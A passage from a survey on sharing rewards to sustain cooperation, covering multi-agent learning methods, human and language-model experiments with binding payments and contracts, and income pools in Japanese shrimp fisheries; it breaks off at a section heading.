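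The main drawback is that agents can withdraw when it suits them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, backward induction rules out gifts as well as cooperation, because an agent has no selfish reason to reward a partner that has already cooperated. Without a known end, agents can make cooperation depend on earlier gifts, but they have to discover such a strategy and trust each other to follow it. A binding commitment to share a fraction of reward solves this problem because the giver cannot later withhold it.

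Agents that decide repeatedly also have more to learn. In experiments by Kölle and colleagues, an agent had to distinguish 4 situations without trading, 36 with trades of 50 percent and 132 with trades of 10 percent. When shares change, what every other agent is trying to achieve also changes, so behaviour that worked earlier may stop working.

The trading results suggest that a useful compromise is to let agents revise their shares only by mutual consent. The pair can then adapt, but neither agent can cancel the agreement on its own just before defecting. In a larger group, requiring unanimous consent might make revision very slow.

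### Incentives that adjust when rewards change

A fixed payment can become too small when the rewards in a game grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DRIVE to address this. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the reported one, and both agents adjust the rewards they learn from.

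In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the adjustment swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. With the usual payoffs, an agent that repeatedly exploits a cooperator would learn from a reward of 0, and its victim from a reward of 4. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. Reward exchange would produce the same payoffs at s = 0, where each agent receives all of the other's reward. DRIVE therefore doesn't need the threshold as an input, because s = 0 is always low enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

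Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in an apple-harvesting game with twelve. They made rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump in steps or fluctuate during training. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. A rival method that exchanges tokens worth 1 did about as well while rewards stayed constant, but cooperation fell in most of the tests with changing rewards. Reward exchange has the same advantage as DRIVE when all rewards grow or shrink in proportion, because s* then stays the same.

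In larger groups, DRIVE can add more reward than it takes away. Suppose one defector earns 4 by exploiting three neighbours who earn nothing, and only the defector sends a report. Each neighbour's adjusted reward rises by 4, a total of 12. The defector's falls by only 4, because the method counts only the largest difference sent back in reply, so the group's total rises by 8. That is harmless in a training signal, but people or firms couldn't pay one another the extra 8 without an outside source of money.

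DRIVE also relies on honest replies. A defector still faces a penalty as long as at least one neighbour follows the rules, but an agent that reports false differences can penalise others without justification. If nobody replies, the agents play the original game.

### Cooperation without payments

Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate how others are doing from a model of their own reward, and they don't exchange reward. Other systems based on social preferences, including that of Wei and colleagues, need to see the others' true rewards. In Clean Up, agents using the estimates did only slightly worse than agents that saw true rewards. In Commons Harvest, they collected twice as much as selfish learners, but less than agents that saw true rewards.

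Because these agents do not transfer reward to one another, an agent that works for the group's benefit may get nothing for it. In Clean Up, the most productive group had agents that saw true rewards and valued the others' success. Its five agents collected about 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. In a group with self-referenced estimates and a dislike of inequality, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but the total was about 12 percent lower. Under reward exchange, the full-time cleaner still received a share of the benefits, whereas these agents had to divide the cleaning for all of them to benefit.

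The difference is starker in Escape Room, where three of five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it and earned nothing. The best self-referenced agents reached the highest possible total, 17, but the same three took the loss in every episode. When Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of who had been ahead, the agents shared the lever-pulling more evenly, but the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum. A contract that divided the 17 equally would give each agent 3.4, but it would still have to get three agents to pull the lever at once, since an agent that pulls alone loses 1 and lets no one out.

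## Experiments with binding payments between people and between language models

In most experiments on binding payments, one player promises another a set amount for cooperating rather than a fixed proportion of its own reward, so these experiments provide little evidence about the value of s*. They provide more evidence about whether people and language models will commit to payments large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and whether they then cooperate.

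In the laboratory experiments closest to reward exchange, participants divide what they produce. Some of these experiments are modelled on fisheries. *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation* (Casari and Cason, 2012) describes a partnership game in which both partners had to make an effort to produce a joint surplus, and one of them controlled its division. When that partner could promise the other a bonus without being bound to pay it, both made a high effort twice as often. Enforceable contracts worked better than such promises. Earlier experiments had found that informal agreements sometimes did better than formal ones, so the advantage of enforcement may depend on the game.

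### Paying the other player to cooperate

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed the compensation mechanism. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player first makes a binding promise to pay the other a chosen amount for cooperating. Both players see the promises and then decide whether to cooperate.

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, were the first to test the mechanism in this game with people. They used these payoffs:

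| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| First defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

The first player gains 3 by defecting and the second gains 4, whatever the other player does. If the first player receives 3 for cooperating and the second receives 4, both are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If each receives one unit more, cooperation is strictly dominant for both. The cooperation rate rose from 26 percent without payments to 50 percent with them. Andreoni and Varian considered this encouraging, but found some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity also influenced their choices.

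Under reward exchange, s* in this game is 0.6. The second player sets the limit, because by cooperating it gives up 4 and adds 6 to the first player's reward.

### Three unequal dilemmas

In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2005), Charness, Fréchette and Qin ran a harder test with 144 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them graduate students or undergraduates with high grades. Each participant played one of three games for 25 rounds, with partners changing at random within a group of four. In six of the nine sessions, players could promise to pay each other for cooperating. The values of s* in the table follow from the payoffs.

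| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| Both defect | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| s* | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Cooperation without payments | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with payments | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

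Payments raised cooperation substantially in all three games, but secured it least often in Game 3. That game is not a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, because the total reward falls from 60 to 52 when only one player cooperates. Cooperation would become dominant there only if the players kept less than 40 percent of their own rewards, which is less than an equal split. But s* doesn't explain why people cooperated more in Game 2 than in Game 1. The relative gain from cooperation may matter more. If both players cooperate instead of defecting, the total reward almost doubles in Game 2, rises by 77 percent in Game 1, and rises by a third in Game 3.

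The test was harder because sensible payments don't make cooperation dominant in these games. In Game 1, the first player gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator but loses 20 by cooperating with a defector. A payment to the first player of between 12 and 20 therefore makes cooperation worthwhile only if the first player expects the second to cooperate too. For the second player, the range is 8 to 16. The table shows the game after the first player promises 12 and the second promises 16. It also shows the game after the players split all rewards equally.

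| Choices | Game 1 | After the two promises | After an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 44, 48 | 46, 46 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 8, 60 | 24, 44 | 34, 34 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 20 | 30, 30 |
| Both defect | 28, 24 | 28, 24 | 26, 26 |

With the promised payments, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so each player has to guess what the other will do. With an equal split, or any s below 0.6, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. People might therefore cooperate more under reward exchange than they did with payments, at least in Games 1 and 2, but the experiment did not test this.

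Payments for cooperation are also weaker than reward transfer because they don't reduce the payer's own temptation to defect. A player who promises to pay a cooperating partner owes the money whether or not it cooperates itself, whereas giving away a share of its reward would make defecting less tempting. Consistent with this, Charness and colleagues found that people cooperated more when their partner had promised them more, but the amount they themselves had promised to pay made no detectable difference.

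### Offers that are only just enough

In about 68 percent of cases, both players promised enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If their promises were independent and equally likely to be sufficient, each player promised enough a little over 80 percent of the time.

But promises that only just met the minimum worked poorly. Depending on the game, cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when at least one promise was exactly at the minimum than when the promises were too small, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both exceeded the minimum. Charness and colleagues compare a minimal promise to an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The recipient loses nothing by refusing a minimal offer, and refusing punishes a partner who tried to keep the whole gain.

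A sharing contract with s just below s* would have the same weakness. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma at s = 0.74, someone who resents the terms can defect and reduce a cooperator's payoff by almost 2 while losing only 0.04. At s = 0.6, they would lose 0.6 by defecting, so a group of people would probably want to share more than the theoretical minimum.

Even when both promises exceeded the minimum and the theory predicted mutual cooperation, both players cooperated only 69 percent of the time in Game 1, 64 percent in Game 2 and 33 percent in Game 3.

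In all three games, pairs whose promises were sufficient cooperated most often when the two promises were equal, and least often when the promises widened the gap between their final rewards. In Game 1, 77 percent cooperated when the promises were equal, 52 percent when they narrowed the gap and 40 percent when they widened it. A narrower gap made only the player who gained from it more likely to cooperate, so people seem to have cared more about not getting the worse deal than about equality itself. This could make it hard to agree on a transfer matrix that favours some members, even if everyone would gain from signing.

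The economist Juergen Bracht tested the same mechanism in a simpler game, so that the best decision would not depend on beliefs about the partner. The results were again encouraging, though other motives sometimes conflicted with the incentives the payments created.

### Contracts written by language models

In the experiments with people, each player made its own promise. Tewolde and colleagues instead let language models propose complete contracts and vote on them. Their procedure had four steps:

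1. Each model proposes a contract that specifies payments between the players for particular actions. The payments add no new reward.
2. Each model votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. The models see the winning contract and decide whether to accept it.
4. They play the game once.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

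The models played in every possible combination. Two of their four games were a Prisoner's Dilemma with an s* of 2/3 and a three-player public goods game with an s* of 1/2. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower one receives that price plus 2, and the other player receives the lower price minus 2. If the prices match, both players receive that price. In the fourth, the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who can share the returns or keep them.

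Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of playing another round together after each round. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent history and, in one version, the history of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, a player can let a mediator decide for it according to a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise.

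The table shows average rewards on a scale where 0 percent corresponds to everyone defecting and 100 percent to everyone cooperating.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's history | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer chain of histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
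| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts did best overall, and their lead was largest in the public goods game, the only game with three players. Repetition did better than contracts in the Trust Game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in an equilibrium, so the differences come from how well the models used them.

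Much of the contracts' lead came from the weaker models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest, but they chose actions more easily once a contract had changed the payoffs. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action as dominant and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 99 percent. Without a mechanism, the same process reduced cooperation further.

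### Good and bad contracts

Most of the proposed contracts worked as intended. They made cooperation at least weakly dominant (never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better) 94 percent of the time in the public goods game and 81 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, the success rate was 83 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 50 to 67 percent for the other models.

An equal split would be a simpler contract for the Trust Game, because the model proposing it doesn't have to work out a payment for each action. The two players have 20 between them if the investor entrusts the extra money and 8 if not, whatever the partner does with the returns. If they split everything equally, the investor gets 10 by investing and 4 by holding back, so it invests. The partner gains nothing by keeping the returns.

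When models could choose their payments freely, some also did much better than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent on the same scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 that each player gets when nobody contributes, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Under reward exchange, identical players who all cooperate end up with equal rewards, so a generous player would have less opportunity to give away its gain.

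Contracts helped less in Stag Hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a separate check. Contracts raised the average reward from 3.7 to 4.3 out of a possible 5, while the other mechanisms raised it to between 4.7 and 5. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 with contracts. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium in this game, so cooperation mainly required assurance that the other player would hunt it too. Writing a contract may have complicated the task needlessly for the weaker models.

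### Negotiating on a board of coloured squares

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate before playing a longer game, which gives them more to negotiate about than a one-shot game. Two players start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise, it gets nothing.

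On some boards both players can reach the goal alone, on some neither can, and on others only the red player can. During the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but these promises aren't binding. The models didn't keep 32 percent of their promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The share of unkept promises ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B.

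Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds of binding contract, which the players negotiated before their first move:

- A tile contract lists the squares that each player will pay for on the other's behalf. A program makes the payments, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
- A natural-language contract is the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it and decides whether it covers a particular move.
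- A points contract commits a player to hand over up to 20 points when it reaches the goal.

The points contract is the most similar to reward transfer, because it transfers final rewards and leaves the players free to choose their moves. But it transfers a fixed amount instead of a proportion.

The tile contract raised joint reward from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with a tile contract, and 46 percent with a natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but these boards required four. Players made up more of the difference under tile contracts, where they made twice as many further promises as under natural-language contracts. Under natural-language contracts, players who declined to trade usually cited the contract as a reason,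 even though it covered too few squares.

### Who gained from the contracts

On boards where only the red player could finish alone, tile contracts raised the blue player's average reward by 68 percent and did not significantly change the red player's. In about half of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares, even though the red player could have asked for more in return for its help. Under the points contracts, by contrast, only one player was to receive any points on 39 percent of these boards.

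The same boards illustrate the difference between a contract that makes cooperation worthwhile and one that is worth signing. Suppose both players can reach the goal in six moves, but the blue player needs the red player to pay for one of its moves. Helping lowers the red player's score from 70 to 65 and raises the blue player's from 0 to 75. Under reward exchange, the red player will therefore help if each player keeps less than 94 percent of its own reward.

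| Agreement | Red player | Blue player |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no help | 70 | 0 |
| Each keeps 90 percent | 66 | 74 |
| Each keeps 50 percent | 70 | 70 |
| Only blue shares, giving red 10 percent | 72.5 | 67.5 |

At s = 0.9, the red player helps but ends up with less than it could have had without an agreement. It gains from equal sharing only if each player keeps less than half of its own reward. If only the blue player shares, giving the red player a tenth of its reward is enough to make the agreement worthwhile for both. Unequal transfers therefore matter when one player can do well alone.

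The study used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. All were from 2025, and most were smaller or older than that year's strongest models. Each played only against a copy of itself, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board once with each type of contract. The results may not apply to newer models or to negotiations between different models.

### Models that act as if they care

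The threshold s* assumes that agents care only about their own income. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) estimates how much weight a language model appears to put on another player's reward. The model was Gemini Pro, from the generation before Gemini 4. In one of the games, two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns its own output times the difference between 15 and the total output. Selfish firms each produce 5 and earn 25. Their combined earnings would be highest if each produced 3.75, which would earn each about 28.

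Write θ for the weight on the other firm's profit. A firm that maximises its own profit plus θ times the other's will choose its output x so that

θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y,

where y is the other firm's output. If the other firm produces 5, an output of 5 implies a weight of 0 and an output of 4 implies a weight of 0.4.

In a ten-round game, one copy of Gemini Pro began to reduce its output in the second round and the other followed. By the fifth round both produced 3.75, which implies a weight of 1. Yao and colleagues then made one copy raise its output to 5.625. The other responded by producing 5, slightly more than would have maximised its profit, and its estimated weight fell to 0. After the first copy cut its output sharply, the weight returned to 1. In a test of how agents behave near the end of the game, the weight fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and 0 in the last.

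### Why concern reduces the need to share

An agent that puts some weight on its partner's income needs a smaller stake in that income to cooperate. Suppose two agents each keep a fraction s, and one of them can give up g to add L to the other's reward. Cooperating changes its own income by (1 − s)L − sg and its partner's by sL − (1 − s)g. It cooperates if the first amount plus θ times the second is positive. For θ below 1, this gives

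s < (L − θg) / ((1 − θ)(L + g)).

When θ = 0, this is the usual limit, L/(L + g). In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, where g = 1 and L = 3, the limit rises quickly with θ:

| Weight on the partner's income (θ) | Limit on s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 |
| 1/3 | 1 |

An agent that gives its partner's income a weight above 1/3 cooperates without a contract. An agent with a weight of 0.2 would defect without one, but cooperates if each agent keeps 85 percent of its own reward. Under that contract, cooperating lowers its own income by 0.4 and raises its partner's by 2.4, a gain it values at 0.48.

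Designing a contract around this weight would be risky. If the agent's concern disappears after a defection or in the last round, as Gemini Pro's apparently did, the agent gains 0.4 by defecting at s = 0.85, and the contract would fail when the agents most needed it. At s = 0.74, the agent would still do better by cooperating, and identical agents lose nothing from the extra sharing if they all cooperate.

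The estimated weight also depended on the circumstances. When Yao and colleagues told the model to consider only the current round, it played selfishly. To prompt cooperative play in a second game, about bidding for a shared resource, they told the model that all players would gain from lower bids and advised it to match low bids and punish high ones. Cooperation failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of everyone's actions, and also when the firms' circumstances differed too much.

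A high weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a model cares about its partner. A selfish agent that expects retaliation will also hold back in a repeated game, but has no reason to do so in the last round. Gemini Pro's choices look at least as much like this strategy as like concern for its partner. In single-round games, where retaliation is impossible, five of the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected.

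### People and models compared

The experiments used different games and procedures, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| | People, Charness and colleagues | Models, Tewolde and colleagues | Models, Wyse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they offer enough? | 68% of pairs of promises made mutual cooperation an equilibrium | 81% of contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation weakly dominant | Contracts covered about 2.6 squares where players needed 4 |
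| Did they accept? | No acceptance needed | Usually | 86% of the time |
| Did they then cooperate? | 43–68% | 84% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Both finished 79% of the time with tile contracts where each needed the other |

The models had an easier task than people did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When players make separate promises, one who offers too little can spoil the agreement, whereas the models needed only one of them to propose a good contract and a vote to select it. People might also do better if they voted on a complete contract.

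People often promised large enough payments to support cooperation but then defected anyway, especially when the payments were only just large enough or they had reason to doubt their partner. Language models usually followed a well-designed contract once they had accepted it, but had more trouble designing one as the game became more complicated. Reward exchange could help with both problems, since it can make cooperation each player's best choice whatever the others do, and the players only have to agree on one number.

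## Fisheries and firms that already share profits

Some Japanese fishing crews have shared their earnings since the 1960s. Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008), in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, cite a 1988 census that counted 147 fishing groups pooling their income. These pools can differ from reward exchange because the crews share what the catch sells for, while each may still pay for its own boat and fuel and put in its own hours at sea.

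### When costs stay private

Under reward exchange, an agent that gives up g by cooperating bears only s × g of the loss, and the formula for s* depends on this. Money can be divided in this way, but tiredness can't. If cooperating takes effort that nobody else shares, the agent bears all of g and cooperates only when

(1 − s)/(n − 1) × L > g, or s < 1 − (n − 1)g/L.

The table compares the two limits for the fully mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator gives up 1 and the others gain 3 in total.

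| Number of agents | Limit on s, cost shared | Limit on s, cost private |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | none works |
| 10 | 0.25 | none works |

With four or more agents, no amount of sharing makes the effort worthwhile. Even an equal split, which resolves every social dilemma when costs are shared, works here only if L is more than n times g.

Bengt Holmström proved a general result of this kind in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If team members each choose their own effort, bear the burden of that effort alone and divide everything they produce, no division makes the best level of effort a Nash equilibrium, because a member who slacks off saves all of the effort but loses only part of the product. Holmström's remedy is to let the team give up some of its output, for example to an outside owner, when the total falls short. Reward exchange can't use this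 remedy because it may not destroy rewards or send them outside the group.

In a fishery, though, crews left to themselves work too hard. Each boat takes fish that others would have caught, so the group gains if everyone fishes less. Pooling catches encourages crews to do so. A crew that shares in its partners' catch loses something when it takes fish from them, so it takes account of the harm it does. It also gives away part of its own catch while paying the full cost of landing it, which leads to ordinary shirking that is useful up to a point.

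### Balancing overfishing against shirking

Heintzelman and colleagues propose dividing a fishery's boats into competing groups, each of which splits its revenue equally among its members. Members of larger groups shirk more, so with the right group size, shirking should cancel out overfishing.

Their numerical example is about an industry, but it applies equally well to a fishery. Suppose there are 12 identical boats. Each unit of fishing effort costs a boat 3 and brings in a catch worth 19 − X, where X is the total effort of all the boats. Their equations give the following results.

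| Groups | Boats in each | Total effort | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 11.1 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.25 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.67 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

When the 12 boats form four groups of three, they reach the highest possible profit, 3.5 times what they earn separately. If all 12 join one pool, nobody fishes, because even the first unit of effort costs a boat 3 and would bring it only a twelfth of 19, or 1.58.

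To see why groups of three work, suppose total effort is 8 and one boat considers fishing slightly more. For each extra unit of effort, its own catch rises by 10.33 and the other 11 boats' combined catch falls by 7.33. The 12 boats together gain 3, which only just covers the cost of the extra effort.

- A boat on its own gains 10.33 and pays 3, so it fishes more.
- In a group of three, the boat's two partners lose 1.33, so the group gains 9. The boat receives a third of this, or 3, which exactly matches its cost.
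- In a single pool of 12, the pool gains 3 and the boat receives 0.25. It still pays 3, so it would rather fish less.

If the 12 boats pooled their costs too, the boat would also pay only 0.25 and would have no reason to fish more or less. The theory of s* describes this case. Heintzelman and colleagues likewise find that one large pool is best when effort costs nothing, because no private cost then distorts the choice.

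In general, the best number of groups is

1 + (n − 1) × c/A,

where c is the cost of a unit of effort and A is the value of the catch per unit when total effort is at its best level. Here that is 1 + 11 × 3/11 = 4. The more of a boat's revenue goes on private costs, the smaller the groups have to be.

Heintzelman and colleagues also consider a rule that partly rewards members for their own contribution. In this example, it lets a single pool reach the best result without separate groups. In terms of reward exchange, each boat keeps a third of its own revenue, as it would in a group of three, and splits the rest equally among the other 11. When costs are private, sharing more than this does harm because the boats fish too little. The group therefore has to find the right value of s, whereas with shared costs it can choose any value between 1/n and s*.

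### The temptation to leave

In groups of three, each boat earns 5.33. If one boat left and fished just as well on its own, it would earn about 38, because it would work at full effort while the boats still in groups cut back. The groups therefore need something to keep boats from leaving. Heintzelman and colleagues suggest that working in a team may be more productive, that fishing alone may be impossible, or that a contract may bar boats that leave from competing. In this example, four groups are stable only if a lone boat is at most 39 percent as productive per hour as a boat in a team.

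When leaving is easier than that, smaller groups can still help. In an example from Heintzelman and colleagues, lone boats are 56 percent as productive, so groups of three would break up. Six pairs would earn 54.1, about three times what 12 separate boats earn.

Members may also want to move between groups. Total effort depends only on the number of groups, but members of a larger group shirk more and earn less, so they would prefer a smaller one. If groups must accept every applicant, nobody gains by moving once group sizes differ by at most one.

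### The laboratory test

In *Output Sharing in Partnerships as a Common Pool Resource Management Instrument* (2007), Schott, Mestelman, Muller and Neil Buckley had twelve people harvest from a shared resource for 15 rounds, either separately or in groups of four or six that shared equally. Group size significantly affected total effort. Changing partners every round instead of keeping the same ones made no significant difference to effort, but it made earnings more equal.

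Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, in *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, added sessions in which people could message each other. In total, 576 people took part in 48 sessions, including nine from the earlier experiment. Each person had 28 units of effort. A unit earned 3.25 in a private activity or a share of the harvest from the common resource. When people put a total of X units into the common resource, the harvest was 32.5X − 0.09375X².

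The best total effort is 156. Selfish individuals should choose a total of 288 if they share nothing and 156 if they share in groups of four. By the same equations, they should choose only about 92 in groups of six. The last column below shows how much of the possible gain from the resource people obtained, calculated from their average effort.

| Arrangement | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Share of possible gain |
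|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, no messages | 288 | 284 | 32% |
| No sharing, messages among all 12 | below 288 | 263 | 53% |
| Fixed groups of four, no messages | 156 | 150 | almost 100% |
| Fixed groups of four, messages within the group | 234 | 228 | 79% |
| Changing groups of four, messages within the group | 156 to 234 | 187 | 96% |
| Changing groups of four, messages within separate fixed groups | 156 | 167 | 99% |

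Without messages, the theory predicted people's behavior remarkably well. Sharing also reduced overharvesting far more than letting all 12 people talk did. But once partners could talk, they agreed to stop shirking, and each group began to act like a single competitor against the other two. The prediction of 234 is what three such competitors would choose.

This is a serious weakness, since crews that share their income usually know each other and talk. Buckley and colleagues suggest keeping partners anonymous or drawing them from different communities, which seems hard to arrange in a fishing village. They also mention two fishing communities in Tonga, one that shares its catch within fixed groups and another that shares informally within random groups. The second catches significantly more per unit of effort, which fits the experiment, but the two communities can differ in many other ways.

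The researchers set the size of the groups in these experiments, but in *Size Matters (in Output-Sharing Groups)*, participants voted on how many groups to form. They chose the best number in most cases, and sharing removed between 50 and 71 percent of the inefficiency. People can therefore find a good arrangement for themselves, at least when they are all in the same position.

### Pink shrimp in Suruga Bay

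The best-documented pool is in Suruga Bay, southwest of Tokyo, where 120 boats work in pairs to catch a small pink shrimp called sakuraebi. Uchida and Baba, in *Fishery management and the pooling arrangement in the Sakuraebi Fishery in Japan*, write that before the crews pooled, they raced to reach the few small patches where the shrimp gather. Boats collided, nets tangled, and one skipper threw a burning torch into a rival's net.

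After a poor season in 1964, many crews feared the fishery would collapse. Five boat owners in the district of Yui tried pooling in 1966, and a committee began to coordinate fishing across the whole bay in 1967. The following spring, crews caught so much shrimp that the price fell to 20 yen a kilogram, and they angrily dumped more than half of one day's catch into the sea. All three fishing districts set up pools that autumn.

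The district pools lasted until 1976 but did not work well. Crews no longer competed with others from their own district, but the districts competed with each other and often broke the committee's agreements. One reason was that each district's cooperative kept the 3 percent fee on whatever its own boats landed. In 1977 the districts merged their pools into one and included the fee in it.

Under the theory of competing groups, crews who pay their own costs and share their revenue with dozens of other boats should fish very little. The crews in the failed district pools fished heavily instead. They seem to have behaved more like the laboratory groups whose members could talk, which stopped shirking and raced the other groups. Where members can control shirking, several rival pools may only replace the race between boats with a race between pools, and a single pool works better.

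The unified pool shares revenue almost completely. Crews first deduct fees and storage charges and, in two districts, the cost of fuel. Under the division in force until 2007, boat owners received 47 percent of the remainder and crew members 53 percent. Each boat gets an equal part of the owners' share, and crew members receive equal pay, except that skippers and engineers get 20 percent more. If a boat lands an extra $1,000 of shrimp, its owner therefore receives less than $4 of it. Owners still pay for their own boats and nets.

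Because a crew gains so little by catching more, it has no reason to race and hardly any reason to work. The fishery limits shirking in other ways. The committee decides each day whether to fish, where each boat goes and how much to catch, and all the boats start and stop hauling on a radio signal. At the auction, every box carries the name of the boat that landed it, so everyone can see a poor catch. Crew members told Uchida and Baba that some minor shirking occurs but has never been a severe problem.

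The inflation-adjusted price was below 1,000 yen a kilogram until the late 1960s and has since stayed at around 2,000 yen or more. Before the committee existed, crews landed between 3,000 and 11,000 boxes a day. They now land about 4,000, which is as much as local processors can dry in the sun. In 1993 an owner received more than $200,000, before maintenance costs, for about 50 nights of fishing.

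It is less clear whether the shrimp benefited. Scientists have no estimate of the total stock, and the committee sets the catch based mainly on prices and how much shrimp processors have in store. Crews have reduced their autumn catch since the mid-1980s so that more young shrimp survive to spawn, but Uchida and Baba conclude that the effect on the stock is uncertain.

The pool also did little to reduce waste. All 120 boats go out on every fishing night, but only about half lower their nets. If one owner buys a better navigation system, others do too, because nobody wants to seem to be living off someone else's investment. Sharing revenue does not directly help owners with these costs. Uchida and Baba think the crews may eventually have to pool all their costs too, which would in effect turn the fishery into a single company.

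### Two groups of boats in Toyama Bay

Everyone in Suruga Bay joined the pool, so it has no comparison group. In Toyama Bay, on Japan's west coast, crews with and without a pool catch the same species, a glass shrimp called shiroebi. Carpenter and Seki's *Do Social Preferences Increase Productivity?* compares seven boats that have pooled since the early 1960s with five that don't. The two groups use the same harbour and fish on alternate days.

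The seven boats share their income, operating expenses and the cost of nets, so they are closer to reward exchange than the crews in Suruga Bay. Owners still pay for their own boats and other equipment. Carpenter and Seki recorded the hauls from 115 trips and found that the pooling boats typically caught 0.4 standard deviations more than the others. The pooling crews search for shrimp together, tell each other what they learn and take turns at the best spots, which a crew that keeps its whole catch has no reason to give away.

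This is evidence that pooling doesn't have to make crews lazy, but it can't show that pooling caused the larger catches. The crews outside the pool had about as much experience of shrimp fishing overall, but they only began to fish for shiroebi in 1992, 30 years after the pooling crews. There are also only 12 boats, and a larger catch per trip doesn't show that the crews are conserving the stock.

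Crews that pool their income may also differ in character from those that don't. Carpenter and Seki had fishers and students play a public goods game in which they could pay to show disapproval, and found a link between the fishers' social preferences and their productivity at work. Matsui, Shimamura and Goto (2023), in *Adoption of a Pooling System and Social Preferences*, compared clam fishers who pool with others who don't. Those in pools showed more reciprocity and less dislike of inequality. Their weaker dislike of inequality is surprising, because they divide their income equally. People who strongly dislike unequal effort may avoid pools, or years of pooling may make people more relaxed about it.

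### Who joins and who leaves

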